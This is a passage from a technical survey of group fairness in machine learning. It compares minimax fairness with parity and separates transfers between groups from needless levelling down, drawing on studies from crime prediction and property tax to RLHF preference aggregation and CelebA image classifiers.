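| 0.50 (minimax) | 18.8% | 18.8% | 150 | 38 | 188 |
| 0.00 (best for B) | 26.1% | 15.9% | 209 | 32 | 241 |
| Separate: 1.00 for A, 0.00 for B | 15.9% | 15.9% | 127 | 32 | 159 |

The Pareto front for a shared cut-off runs from 0 to 1. Outside that range both groups do worse. For example, a cut-off of 1.2 gives error rates of 16.3% and 29.7%. Ordinary training gives a cut-off of 0.83, and minimax fairness gives 0.5. Moving from 0.83 to 0.5 removes about 9 errors in B and adds about 20 in A, where there are 42 more false alarms but 22 fewer missed positives.

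As the cut-off falls from 0.83 to 0.5, each error removed in B adds more errors in A. At 0.83 the ratio is one to one. That cut-off has the lowest average error, and at any other ratio a small move up or down would reduce the total. At 0.5 the ratio is four errors added in A for each one removed in B. Because A has four times as many members, its accuracy then falls at the same rate as B's rises.

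With separate cut-offs, each group would have an error of 15.9%, which is lower than under ordinary training. One group's gain requires the other's loss only because the same cut-off is applied to two groups whose scores mean different things.

### Why the conflict arises

Martinez and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this pattern. It assumes unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, and it covers two standard losses, the Brier score (squared error on predicted probabilities) and cross-entropy. Suppose the developer gives each group $a$ a weight $\mu_a$ and minimises the weighted loss. The best shared prediction for a person with inputs $x$ is then

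$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_a \, p(x \mid a)\, p(y \mid x, a)}{\sum_a \mu_a \, p(x \mid a)}.$$

Here $p(y \mid x, a)$ is the best prediction for someone known to belong to group $a$, and $p(x \mid a)$ measures how common those inputs are in that group. The shared prediction is a weighted average of the group-specific ones. It moves closer to a group's own prediction if that group has a larger weight or if the inputs are more common in that group.

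In the example, someone with a score of 0.6 has a 31% chance of being truly positive if they belong to A and a 77% chance if they belong to B. The score is about equally common in both groups, so the blend of the two chances depends almost entirely on the groups' weights. With weights of 80% and 20%, the groups' shares of the population, the blend is 40% and the answer is "no". With equal weights it is 54% and the answer is "yes". The two cut-offs are the scores at which the blend reaches 50%, which are 0.83 under the population weights and 0.5 under equal weights. Changing the weights traces out the rest of the front, and the regulator in MinimaxFair in effect does this.

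For the Brier score, the theorem also splits each group's loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss}_a = \text{irreducible error}_a + \text{average of } \lVert p(y \mid x, a) - h(x) \rVert^2.$$

No choice of weights affects the first part. The second is the penalty a group pays because the shared prediction differs from its own best prediction, and the groups conflict only over this penalty. It disappears for everyone under either of two conditions:

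- **The label does not depend on group, given the inputs.** If a score of 0.6 meant the same chance of being positive in A and B, there would be nothing to blend.
- **The inputs reveal the group.** If some other input showed that a person belonged to B, the blend for that person would consist entirely of B's prediction.

The second condition is similar to the one Singh and colleagues used to show when ordinary training is already minimax fair. Neither condition guarantees that groups have equal error, because one group may have a higher irreducible error.

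Two experiments by Martinez and colleagues fit the theorem. In one, they predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. A model trained in the ordinary way was right for 89.5% of all patients but only 19.0% of the group with the lowest accuracy. Their minimax method raised the lowest group accuracy to 72.6% but cut overall accuracy to 76.2%. The ordinary model had done badly on patients who died, so accuracy must have fallen mainly for those who survived. The notes cannot fully determine which group a patient belongs to, because that would require knowing who will die.

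The other experiment predicted income from census data, with men and women as the groups and sex left out of the inputs. With logistic regression, the minimax method raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%. These changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the experiment showed little trade-off between the groups. Men had the lower accuracy even though they were the larger group.

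### Obstacles to using group membership

If separate predictions remove the conflict, a developer might train one model per group, but the law can prohibit this, as it can in credit and insurance. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Such rules protect people from being treated differently because of their group, but they can also mean that one group gains only if another loses. In the example, a ban on separate cut-offs raises the lowest achievable worst-group error from 15.9% to 18.8%.

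Using a separate model for each group also has practical problems. The developer must know each person's group when the model is in use, and people may not want to disclose it. Each model also learns only from its own group's data, which can hurt a small group most. Martinez and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this disadvantage. They point out that a single flexible model with group as an input can avoid some of it, because the model can use data from one group to learn about another where the groups' best predictions agree.

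Separate models also require groups that do not overlap. To serve women, Black people and older people with separate models, a developer would need one for every combination of the three attributes. Ten overlapping groups could form 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any members.

### A transfer in crime prediction

Diana and colleagues fitted linear regressions to violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, and their results show one group gaining while another loses in real data. Under ordinary training, the starting point, the mean squared error was 0.005 for mostly white communities and, according to the paper's text, 0.3 for mostly Black ones. Minimax training ended with the highest group error just under 0.02.

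The figure of 0.3 is hard to reconcile with the others. The minimax model's error is below 0.02 in every group, so its overall error is also below 0.02. Ordinary training minimizes overall error, so its overall error cannot be higher than the minimax model's. If Black communities had an error of 0.3, they would have to make up less than 7% of the sample, or at most about 106 communities, even if the model predicted all the others perfectly. A starting error of 0.03 would fit far more easily, so 0.3 may be a misprint.

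The correction would matter a good deal for judging the trade-off, because a fall to 0.02 in the error for Black communities is a drop of more than 90% from 0.3 but only about a third from 0.03. In either case, the error for white communities rose from 0.005 to slightly below the new maximum, so it probably more than tripled.

This conflict arose even though the model had each community's group as an input. That met the theorem's second condition, but the theorem also assumes an unrestricted model, and this one was restricted. A linear regression with a group label can add a fixed amount to its predictions for one group, but it cannot give a feature such as income or unemployment more weight in one group than in another. A separate regression for each group could do that, and on the training data every group's error would be at least as low as under any shared regression. These regressions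 might still predict badly for new communities, because the data had 133 features, and a regression with more features than communities can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything useful.

### Better data can help every group

More data may remove the need for a transfer, but only if it is the right kind. In the cut-off example, the developer already knows exactly how scores are distributed, so testing another million people from group B would change nothing. But suppose everyone takes a second test of the same quality, with random errors independent of the first test's, and the developer uses the average score. The minimax cut-off is still 0.5, but the error falls to 12.8% in both groups, from 16.2% and 23.3% under ordinary training with one test. The second test moves the whole front, so both groups are better off than before. They still conflict, because separate cut-offs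 would now give each group an error of 7.9%.

Extra examples from a badly served group help when the model has seen too few to learn that group's pattern. Martinez and colleagues describe earlier work that collects more samples from the groups with the highest error, and they consider it compatible with their own method.

The facial analysis companies audited in Gender Shades made their products more accurate for darker-skinned women without making them less accurate for any other group tested. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini found that error for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Error for lighter-skinned men was already near zero and fell by at most 0.3 points. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7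 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM's gap halved but was still 16.7 points.

The original products were therefore well short of the front the companies could reach. The companies did not have access to the test portraits, so they could not have trained on them directly. Their public statements suggest that they used more varied training data, but they did not disclose exactly what they changed. Collecting such data can harm people in ways that group accuracy does not measure. IBM later built a dataset of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had not agreed to that use.

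The broadest evidence comes from property tax. US counties estimate the value of each home and tax the owner accordingly. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of counties. Nearly all counties had regressive assessments, valuing cheap homes at a higher proportion of their sale price than expensive ones. A major cause is sparse data. An assessor who knows little about individual homes tends to value them all near the local average, which is too high for the cheap ones and too low for the expensive ones.

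Smith and colleagues simulated what would happen if assessors had more information. In one experiment they compared models that used three features of a property with models that used every available feature, up to 12 more. In another, they added neighbourhood data from the Census Bureau to counties' existing valuations. They looked for counties where both accuracy and regressivity changed by a statistically significant amount:

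| Information added | Counties tested | Both measures changed significantly | Both improved | One improved, the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More property features | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on neighbourhoods | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

Regressivity measures how valuation errors vary with price, so these results are not about worst-group accuracy. But the Census data also improved average accuracy across the price range, most for the cheapest and most expensive fifths of homes. On average, then, the gain for cheap homes did not require less accurate valuations of expensive ones.

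The improved valuations were lower for cheap homes and higher for expensive ones, so part of the tax burden would move to owners who had been paying too little. A model can become more accurate for everyone and still leave people who benefited from its mistakes worse off.

Greater accuracy does not always reduce regressivity, either. Owners can appeal a valuation they think is too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes did so at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for expensive homes. Smith and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply where assessors already use good data and models. Those assessors would be closer to the front, where a gain for one group is more likely to require a loss for another.

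### Groups that want different answers from one language model

In all these cases there is a correct answer, and better information can bring the model closer to it for everyone. But users of a language model may disagree about which answer is best. Developers commonly tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model for everyone averages the preferences of different groups.

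Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that this averaging can fail a minority however much data the developer collects. For two groups, the distance between the parameters of the shared reward model and those of a group's own reward model is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D},$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how much the two groups' preferences differ, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features the model uses. The minimum distance for a 20% minority is four times that for an 80% majority. The number of comparisons does not appear in the formula.

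To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate users with different preferences. With equal numbers in each group, a shared reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, the model's accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the minimax idea to rewards. It trains a reward model for each group, then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise it. If the developer does not know who belongs to which group, the algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models and repeats. The researchers tried this with three pairs of simulated groups, measuring how often each group's simulated judge preferred the tuned model's answers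 to those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the figures for the two groups, with the larger group first where the numbers were unequal:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups split 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

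MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every pair, so the table shows no case where one group gained and the other lost. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. It was also possible to please both groups more than the original model did. This is easier to see in a smaller experiment with film reviews, where 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones, because a review can be both.

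Later work found that MaxMin-RLHF is weaker when the worst-off group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes. MaxMin-RLHF came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model had too few comparisons to learn from. SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's data to learn the traits that the groups share, and each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives to each trait. This improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also reports smaller gaps between groups, and better accuracy across them, after separating reward learning by type of preference.

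These methods help a developer find out what a minority wants, but they cannot make one response satisfy people who want opposite things. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user, each preferring a different response. Users get a value of 1 from the response they prefer and 0 from the other. If every user has the same odds of getting each response, the average value is 1/2 whatever those odds are.

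When the groups are unequal in size, the transfer loses more satisfied users in the majority than it gains in the minority. Suppose 80 users want the first response and 20 want the second. Always giving the first satisfies 80 people, all in the majority. The max-min solution is to choose by coin toss, which on average satisfies 40 people in the majority and 10 in the minority. The majority loses 40 satisfied users and the minority gains 10, the same four-to-one ratio as at the minimax cut-off. The developer in this example already knows everyone's preferences, so more data about them would not help.

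If the model knew which type of user was asking, it could give each person the response they prefer and satisfy all 100. This is Martinez and colleagues' second condition in another setting. Brodkey and colleagues note that language models with user accounts often have relevant information, such as custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations. Their algorithm, GLHF, learns a single policy that can respond differently to different groups, including overlapping ones. It is designed to serve each group nearly as well as the best fixed mix of responses for that group, a stricter goal than raising the lowest score.

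They tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the average rating under the best fixed choice for that group by the average rating under the algorithm's choices. A ratio of 1 means the algorithm matched the fixed choice, and higher ratios are worse. The worst group's ratio was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a method that ignored groups. Every group in the test did better under GLHF, so the worst group's gain did not require a loss for any other group.

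This approach works best when members of a group want similar things. It cannot resolve disagreements within a group if the available information does not reveal them. It also cannot help when everyone must receive the same text, such as a public notice, because the developer cannot give readers different versions even when it knows who they are.

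## Losses that help no group

A loss for one group is a transfer if it makes another group's gain possible, and levelling down if it helps nobody. In the first section's hypothetical example, switching from model Q to model R is a transfer, while switching from Q to S is levelling down.

In practice a developer usually starts from a model like P, the one that ordinary training would produce. Replacing P with S mixes the two kinds of loss:

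| Change | Errors in largest group | Errors in middle group | Errors in smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | +12 | +6 | −6 |
| Q to S | +102 | +36 | 0 |
| P to S | +114 | +42 | −6 |

The model in the last row adds 156 errors to remove six. Q removes the same six while adding only 18, so the other 138 help nobody. Comparing a model before and after a fairness method therefore can't show how much of the loss was levelling down rather than a transfer between groups. That depends on whether some other model would have given the worst-served group the same gain with fewer added errors.

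### Minimax fairness compared with parity

Parity can force a developer to level down, but minimax fairness never does. The first section gave the reason in words, and the proof takes one line. If an available model $e$ has error $g$ in every group, and $m$ is a minimax model chosen from the same set, then for every group $k$,

$$\text{err}_k(m) \;\le\; \max_j \text{err}_j(m) \;\le\; \max_j \text{err}_j(e) = g.$$

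If any group does strictly better under $m$, choosing $e$ instead would be levelling down.

Diana and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore equalize error by finding a minimax model and then adding errors to every group whose error rate is below the maximum. Starting from R, the developer would have to deliberately give wrong answers to 42 people in the largest group and nine in the middle one.

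The proof assumes that both models are scored with the same error measure on the same data. It does not cover parity in other rates, such as the true positive rate, and the minimax model's advantage may not hold on new cases. The two rules can also agree, as in the previous section, where the minimax solution with one cut-off for two groups gave both an error of 18.8%. Diana and colleagues explain that minimax solutions generally equalise error for at least two groups, since the developer can keep helping the worst-served group until another becomes equally badly served. The rules give different results when there are more groups, or when one group remains the hardest to predict whatever the developer does.

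Diana and colleagues compared minimax and parity on real data. In one test, linear regression predicted hourly bike rentals in Seoul from 8,760 hours of records, with the four seasons as groups. Moving from minimax to parity raised the error in winter and autumn to the minimax level and lowered it in no season. Fairness between seasons is not a real concern, and the data were chosen partly for technical reasons. Algorithms that enforce parity can give a group a negative weight, so that increasing the error on that group improves the training objective. Negative weights also make exact linear regression impractical, but they never arose with the bike data.

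The other test used COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether 4,904 defendants would reoffend within two years. The groups were defined by race and by sex, and both rules used the same type of classifier. Group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325 under the minimax model, and all fell between 0.38 and 0.39 under parity. Every group's error was therefore more than five percentage points higher under parity than under minimax.

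The developer could not add errors to one group at a time, which would have avoided harming the worst-served group. The classifier was a simple linear rule, and groups defined by race overlap with groups defined by sex, so errors added for one also count against the other. These results are from training data, and neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best classifier, so a better equal-error model may have existed. By the proof above, even that model could not have had a lower error than an exact minimax model for any group.

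### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

In the COMPAS test, researchers set out to show parity at a disadvantage. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern in methods that others had published as improvements. They retested them on CelebA, the set of celebrity portraits, with 13 attributes to recognise and two groups, people labelled male and everyone else. The methods were:

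- oversampling
- training the network to recognise the attribute and the person's sex together
- giving each sex its own output layer
- adversarial training, which discourages the network from using features that reveal a person's sex
- adding a penalty for unequal results to the training loss
- FairMixup, which applies such a penalty to blends of images from the two groups
- adding synthetic images to the training set beforehand

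Each method lowered accuracy for both groups, including the group with lower accuracy to begin with, compared with the same kind of network trained without it. Most methods still narrowed the gap in true positive rates between groups, which is the usual fairness measure. All but one also lowered the true positive rates themselves.

The explanation starts from the perfect fit that undermined Group DRO. Zietlow and colleagues split each group's error into noise $N$ (disagreement in the labels), bias $B$ (error from a model too simple for the data) and variance $V$ (extra error from having learned from one particular sample). The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

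$$|(N_1 + B_1 + V_1) - (N_2 + B_2 + V_2)|.$$

For a simple model on census data, noise and bias dominate. Both show up in the training data, so a method that balances training errors can work. An image dataset typically has one label per picture, so there is no disagreement between labels to measure. A large network can fit every training picture, so its bias is close to zero. The remaining term, the difference in variance $|V_1 - V_2|$, appears only on new images, so balancing the training errors does not reduce it.

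The gap on new images can still shrink, because making a model less accurate often makes its accuracy more equal across groups. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of one group and 85% of another. Replacing a fifth of its answers with coin tosses lowers these figures to 86% and 78%, which narrows the gap from ten points to eight. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that some methods accidentally do something similar, for instance by adding noise to training or supplying unsuitable synthetic images, but they did not test this mechanism separately for each method.

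If variance is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend each portrait with similar ones that share the attribute in question, and trained on the blended images. In an adaptive version, they checked accuracy on held-out images during training and generated more examples for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. The results below are averages over 32 attributes. The four groups are the combinations of sex and correct answer.

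| Groups and training images | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 10,000 images | Ordinary | 89.41% | 85.68% | 23.18 |
| | Synthetic images | 89.58% | 85.91% | 24.65 |
| | Synthetic images, adaptive | 89.57% | 85.93% | 25.00 |
| 4 groups, 160,000 images | Ordinary | 87.37% | 61.74% | 21.99 |
| | Synthetic images | 87.27% | 61.84% | 21.91 |
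| | Synthetic images, adaptive | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.27 |

With two groups, average and worst-group accuracy both rose by only about a fifth of a percentage point, but the gap in true positive rates widened, so a developer who judged by parity would have rejected the change. In the comparison on 13 attributes, the synthetic images also lowered true positive rates, so the claim that everyone benefited holds for accuracy but not for every kind of error.

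With four groups, adaptive sampling raised the lowest accuracy by 6.3 points and cut the average by 1.6, so at least one other group must have lost accuracy. Synthetic images without the adaptive step made very little difference, and so did more real images. Ordinary training had already reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.16% with only 10,000 real images. The contrast fits the studies of training methods, where large gains and real trade-offs appeared mainly when the groups depended on the correct answer. Zietlow and colleagues recommend that developers judge models by the error of the worst-served group and collect more data for that group.

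### The argument against levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell extended the criticism from image classifiers to parity methods in general. Russell had also worked on the CelebA study. The three object to losses for a better-served group that are not causally necessary for any improvement elsewhere, even if the worse-served group gains at the same time. The move from P to S involves such a loss.

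Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer changes the label from "low risk" to "high risk" for the Black patients about whom the system is least certain. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, which eventually become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by relabelling white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors then miss more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patient.

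Losses that help no group can arise without anyone intending them, because they follow from requiring both equality and the highest possible accuracy. Suppose 100 Black patients and 100 white patients will develop cancer, and the system flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. Raising 60 to 80 means flagging people who are less and less likely to be ill, so each step reduces accuracy more than the last. Changing only borderline cases in both groups reduces accuracy less, so the most accurate system with equal detection may well flag about 70 in each. About ten more white patients would then go without a warning, even though missing them does nothing to help Black patients.

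Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, by running examples from their guides. In the Fairlearn example, which predicts high incomes from census data, they enforced parity in three rates: positive predictions, true positives and true negatives. Each time, the rate rose for the worse-off sex and fell for the other. The fall would count as levelling down only if it was unnecessary, so they tried setting a separate threshold for each sex. This raised women's rate of positive predictions to the level reached under parity without changing any decision about men. Men's loss under parity was therefore avoidable, at least on the training data and for a developer free to use separate thresholds.

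How much such a loss matters depends on what the prediction is for. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness*, a website with teaching games on the subject, gives the example of a bail algorithm that wrongly rates many Black defendants as likely to reoffend. Equalising its performance by rating more white defendants as high risk would keep some of them in jail before trial without freeing any Black defendants.

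Mittelstadt and colleagues object to more than the direct harm. Lowering one group's results instead of raising another's can express disregard for the group that asked for help, and it can cause resentment between the two. It also uses up an opportunity to fix the original problem. Most theories of justice that value equality value other things too, such as welfare, so they give little support to equality that benefits nobody. (Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.)

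American equality law has often accepted levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the Supreme Court let the closure stand. In *Cazares v. Barber*, a student won her case after her school kept her out of the National Honor Society, partly because she was pregnant. The school district then cancelled the ceremony and left the programme. The law sets some limits. The Supreme Court ruled against a Virginia county that had closed its public schools to avoid integration, but its reason was that public money was supporting private schools for white students. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), it rejected the idea that segregating prisoners is neutral if every race is segregated equally.

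Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute this tolerance to a formal idea of equality, under which treating everyone equally badly still counts as equal treatment. EU non-discrimination law aims more at substantive equality, meaning real opportunities and standing, and they describe the legal position there as much more complex. They do not conclude that levelled-down software is illegal in either place. They argue that a remedy can satisfy a court without giving the people who complained anything they asked for.

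**When levelling down might be justified.** A strict egalitarian, who values equality above everything else, can accept levelling down even if it brings no other benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider two indirect benefits, one of which is that removing an entrenched advantage can open up opportunities for others. For example, a college that cannot afford to fund every team at the level of its most prestigious men's teams has to cut those teams' budgets. This is closer to a transfer than to levelling down, because the money can go to women's teams.

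The other benefit is protest. Benton County in Oregon responded to a lawsuit against same-sex marriage by suspending marriage licences for all couples until the courts had settled the question. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A software developer could likewise refuse to release a model that is accurate for the majority until it works for everyone, which would put commercial pressure on the buyer. But Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that fairness software works as a protest by default. Its users rarely state such a goal, and a smaller gap between groups does not by itself draw attention to the problem.

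Their argument is strongest for goods like an accurate diagnosis, which one patient can have without taking it from another. It is weaker when the supply is fixed. If a hospital can offer only 100 scans, each extra scan for one group leaves one fewer for the rest, so the loss does help a group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that limited resources make unavoidable from those caused by the method used to enforce fairness.

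### How worst-group accuracy treats needless losses

Levelling down can never raise worst-group accuracy, because the lowest accuracy can't go up if no group's accuracy does. A developer who ranks models by this score would therefore have rejected the methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested on CelebA, while one who looked only at the gap between groups might have adopted them.

But the score does not count levelling down among groups above the minimum, which is why Q and S tie. The smallest group has 100 members, so one lucky prediction in the test set could put S ahead at 77%, despite 138 extra errors elsewhere. Worst-group accuracy also ranks S well above P, giving full credit for the rise from 70% to 76%, although most of the loss in moving from P to S is needless.

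A rule for ties solves part of this. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a version of the criterion under which a developer would not choose a model if some group's accuracy could rise without lowering that of the worst-off group. This rules out S whenever Q is available, as do the two remedies from the first section, Pareto efficiency and a cap on group error. Another option is lexicographic fairness, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst group, then the next. All of these rules depend on the developer having found Q.

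*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* also warns that a rule based on the idea of helping the worst-off can still level down. One such rule requires the expected benefit of the worst-off members to be equal across groups. A developer could satisfy it by lowering the benefit in every group.

### More groups, and newer methods

Levelling down is harder to notice when there are many groups, because the best- and worst-served may each be too small to affect the average much. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, tested four fairness methods on groups formed by combining several attributes. On CelebA the task was to recognise smiling, and the groups combined the dataset's labels for sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. Here are the false positive rates for the best- and worst-served groups, averaged over five runs:

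| Method | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Gap score (lower counts as fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Adversarial | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 0.38 |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |

FairGrad, which reweights groups during training, gave both groups more false alarms than ordinary training did, yet it has a better gap score. The score is the logarithm of the best-served group's true negative rate divided by the worst-served group's. Ordinary training had rates of 92% and 64%, a ratio of 1.44, while FairGrad had rates of 86% and 61%, a ratio of 1.41. The difference in score is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the gap measure did not reflect a clear deterioration. FairGrad ranks last when methods are compared by the worst-served group's rate alone.

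On a second task, detecting anxiety from people's written answers, three of the four methods raised false positive rates for both the best- and the worst-served group. Maheshwari and colleagues count a method as levelling down if it makes *either* of these groups worse off than ordinary training does. This test is loose enough to include what could be a transfer from one group to the other. INLP qualifies on CelebA because the best-served group's rate rose by one point, even though the worst-served group's fell by two. The researchers also found that the methods' advantage shrank as the number of groups grew. On the CelebA portraits, the best method beat ordinary training for the worst-served group by 26 percentage points when groups were based on a single attribute, and by three when they were based on four.

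Results for tabular data, such as loan applications, at first seem different. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks and found that unprivileged groups generally gained while privileged ones lost. Depending on the method, the rate of favourable predictions rose by a statistically large amount for unprivileged groups in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and fell by a large amount for privileged groups in 31.3% to 62.5%. They call this zero-sum, in contrast to the levelling down that others had found in images and text.

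However, the last experiment by Chen and colleagues, which they call preliminary, suggests that the privileged groups' losses can be avoided. They applied a leading method only to the unprivileged groups and left everyone else's predictions unchanged. The unprivileged groups still gained, the privileged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the method covered everyone. The total rate of favourable predictions was only about one percentage point higher. If a bank or employer can accept that increase, the privileged groups' loss was needless in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense. But the law may forbid treating groups differently in this way.

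Parity methods can also lower accuracy across the board on tabular data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* tested a technique that sets separate thresholds for each group to equalise true and false positive rates. It cut both worst-group and average accuracy by 13.3 points. By balanced accuracy, the population lost 5.7 points and the lowest group score fell by less. Equal losses in the average and the minimum could still hide a much larger loss for one group, because the worst-served group may differ between the ordinary model and the adjusted one. When the study tracked each group separately, the hardest-hit group typically lost 7.6 points more than the population. But repeating ordinary training with another random seed produced a difference of 5.6 points, and by balanced accuracy the technique's difference was no larger than the one from changing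 the seed. The evidence therefore points to a general decline. An auditor would probably have noticed it, because the technique's overall accuracy was within one point of ordinary training's in only 1.7% of the cases where it narrowed a gap.

The loss can also be in something other than accuracy, such as how many people see an advert. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make the audiences for housing, job and credit adverts more balanced. In tests with real adverts, the system reduced imbalance as the settlement measured it, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement's measures did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views. Worst-group accuracy would not detect this harm, but checking each group's exposure against a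 set minimum could.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows how a parity ratio can hide a change that affects every group. Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold method to models in eight evaluations, including one on predicting which Lending Club borrowers will default. Before the adjustment, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, almost exact parity. But the model had gone from flagging under 4% of borrowers to flagging about 40% in every income group, though only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Even if it caught every defaulter, it would wrongly flag at least a quarter of the people who repaid.

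The parity rule may not be the only cause. The original model used a standard threshold, but the new thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, which gives more weight to identifying the relatively few defaulters. Narla did not test that objective without the parity rule. Narla also reports how often the model flagged members of each income group, but not how often it was right, so predictions for some groups may have become more accurate even as more of their members faced refusal.

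## What a low score can and cannot show

A group can have the lowest accuracy even if the developer has not neglected it. Its members' outcomes may be hard for any model to predict, more of them may be ill, or its score may be low by chance because the test was small.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. The model was less accurate for Black patients (83%) than overall (87%), but it detected 60% of their enlarged hearts, the highest share for any recorded group, compared with 47% overall. It also raised more false alarms for Black patients, correctly classifying 89% of their normal hearts as normal, compared with 94% overall.

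Accuracy also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the model detected 47% of enlarged hearts and recognised 94% of normal ones in every group. It would be right about 89.3% of the images in a group where 10% show an enlarged heart, but only 82.7% where 24% do, because it would miss more than half of the enlarged hearts. The recorded groups in the study differed by that much. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), which presents a toolbox for testing models group by group, reports a similar pattern with skin lesions. The classifier's accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some of them. AUC, which does not depend on how common the disease is, showed no significant difference.

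### Three causes of group error

Groups can differ in accuracy even when a condition is equally common in all of them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error of a group $a$ into noise, bias and variance, as Zietlow and colleagues later did for image classifiers:

$$\text{err}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a.$$

Noise, $N_a$, is the irreducible error. To tell the other two apart, imagine training the same kind of model on many samples of the same size and letting the resulting models vote on each person. Bias, $B_a$, arises when the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction, and variance, $V_a$, when individual models differ from the majority vote. (In a yes/no task, a model that departs from a mistaken majority is right, so the formula subtracts those departures.)

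Each cause has its own remedy:

| Cause | Typical situation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error (noise) | The inputs say little about the outcome in this group | Measure something new about each person |
| A model that fits the group badly (bias) | One straight line serves groups with different patterns | Use a more flexible model |
| Too little data (variance) | The model has seen few examples from the group | Collect more examples |

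A developer who picks the wrong remedy can waste a lot of resources. For example, adding a new measurement helps little if the model is too simple to use it.

Chen and colleagues found one gap that too little data seems to explain. When they predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Their projections suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could close the gap completely.

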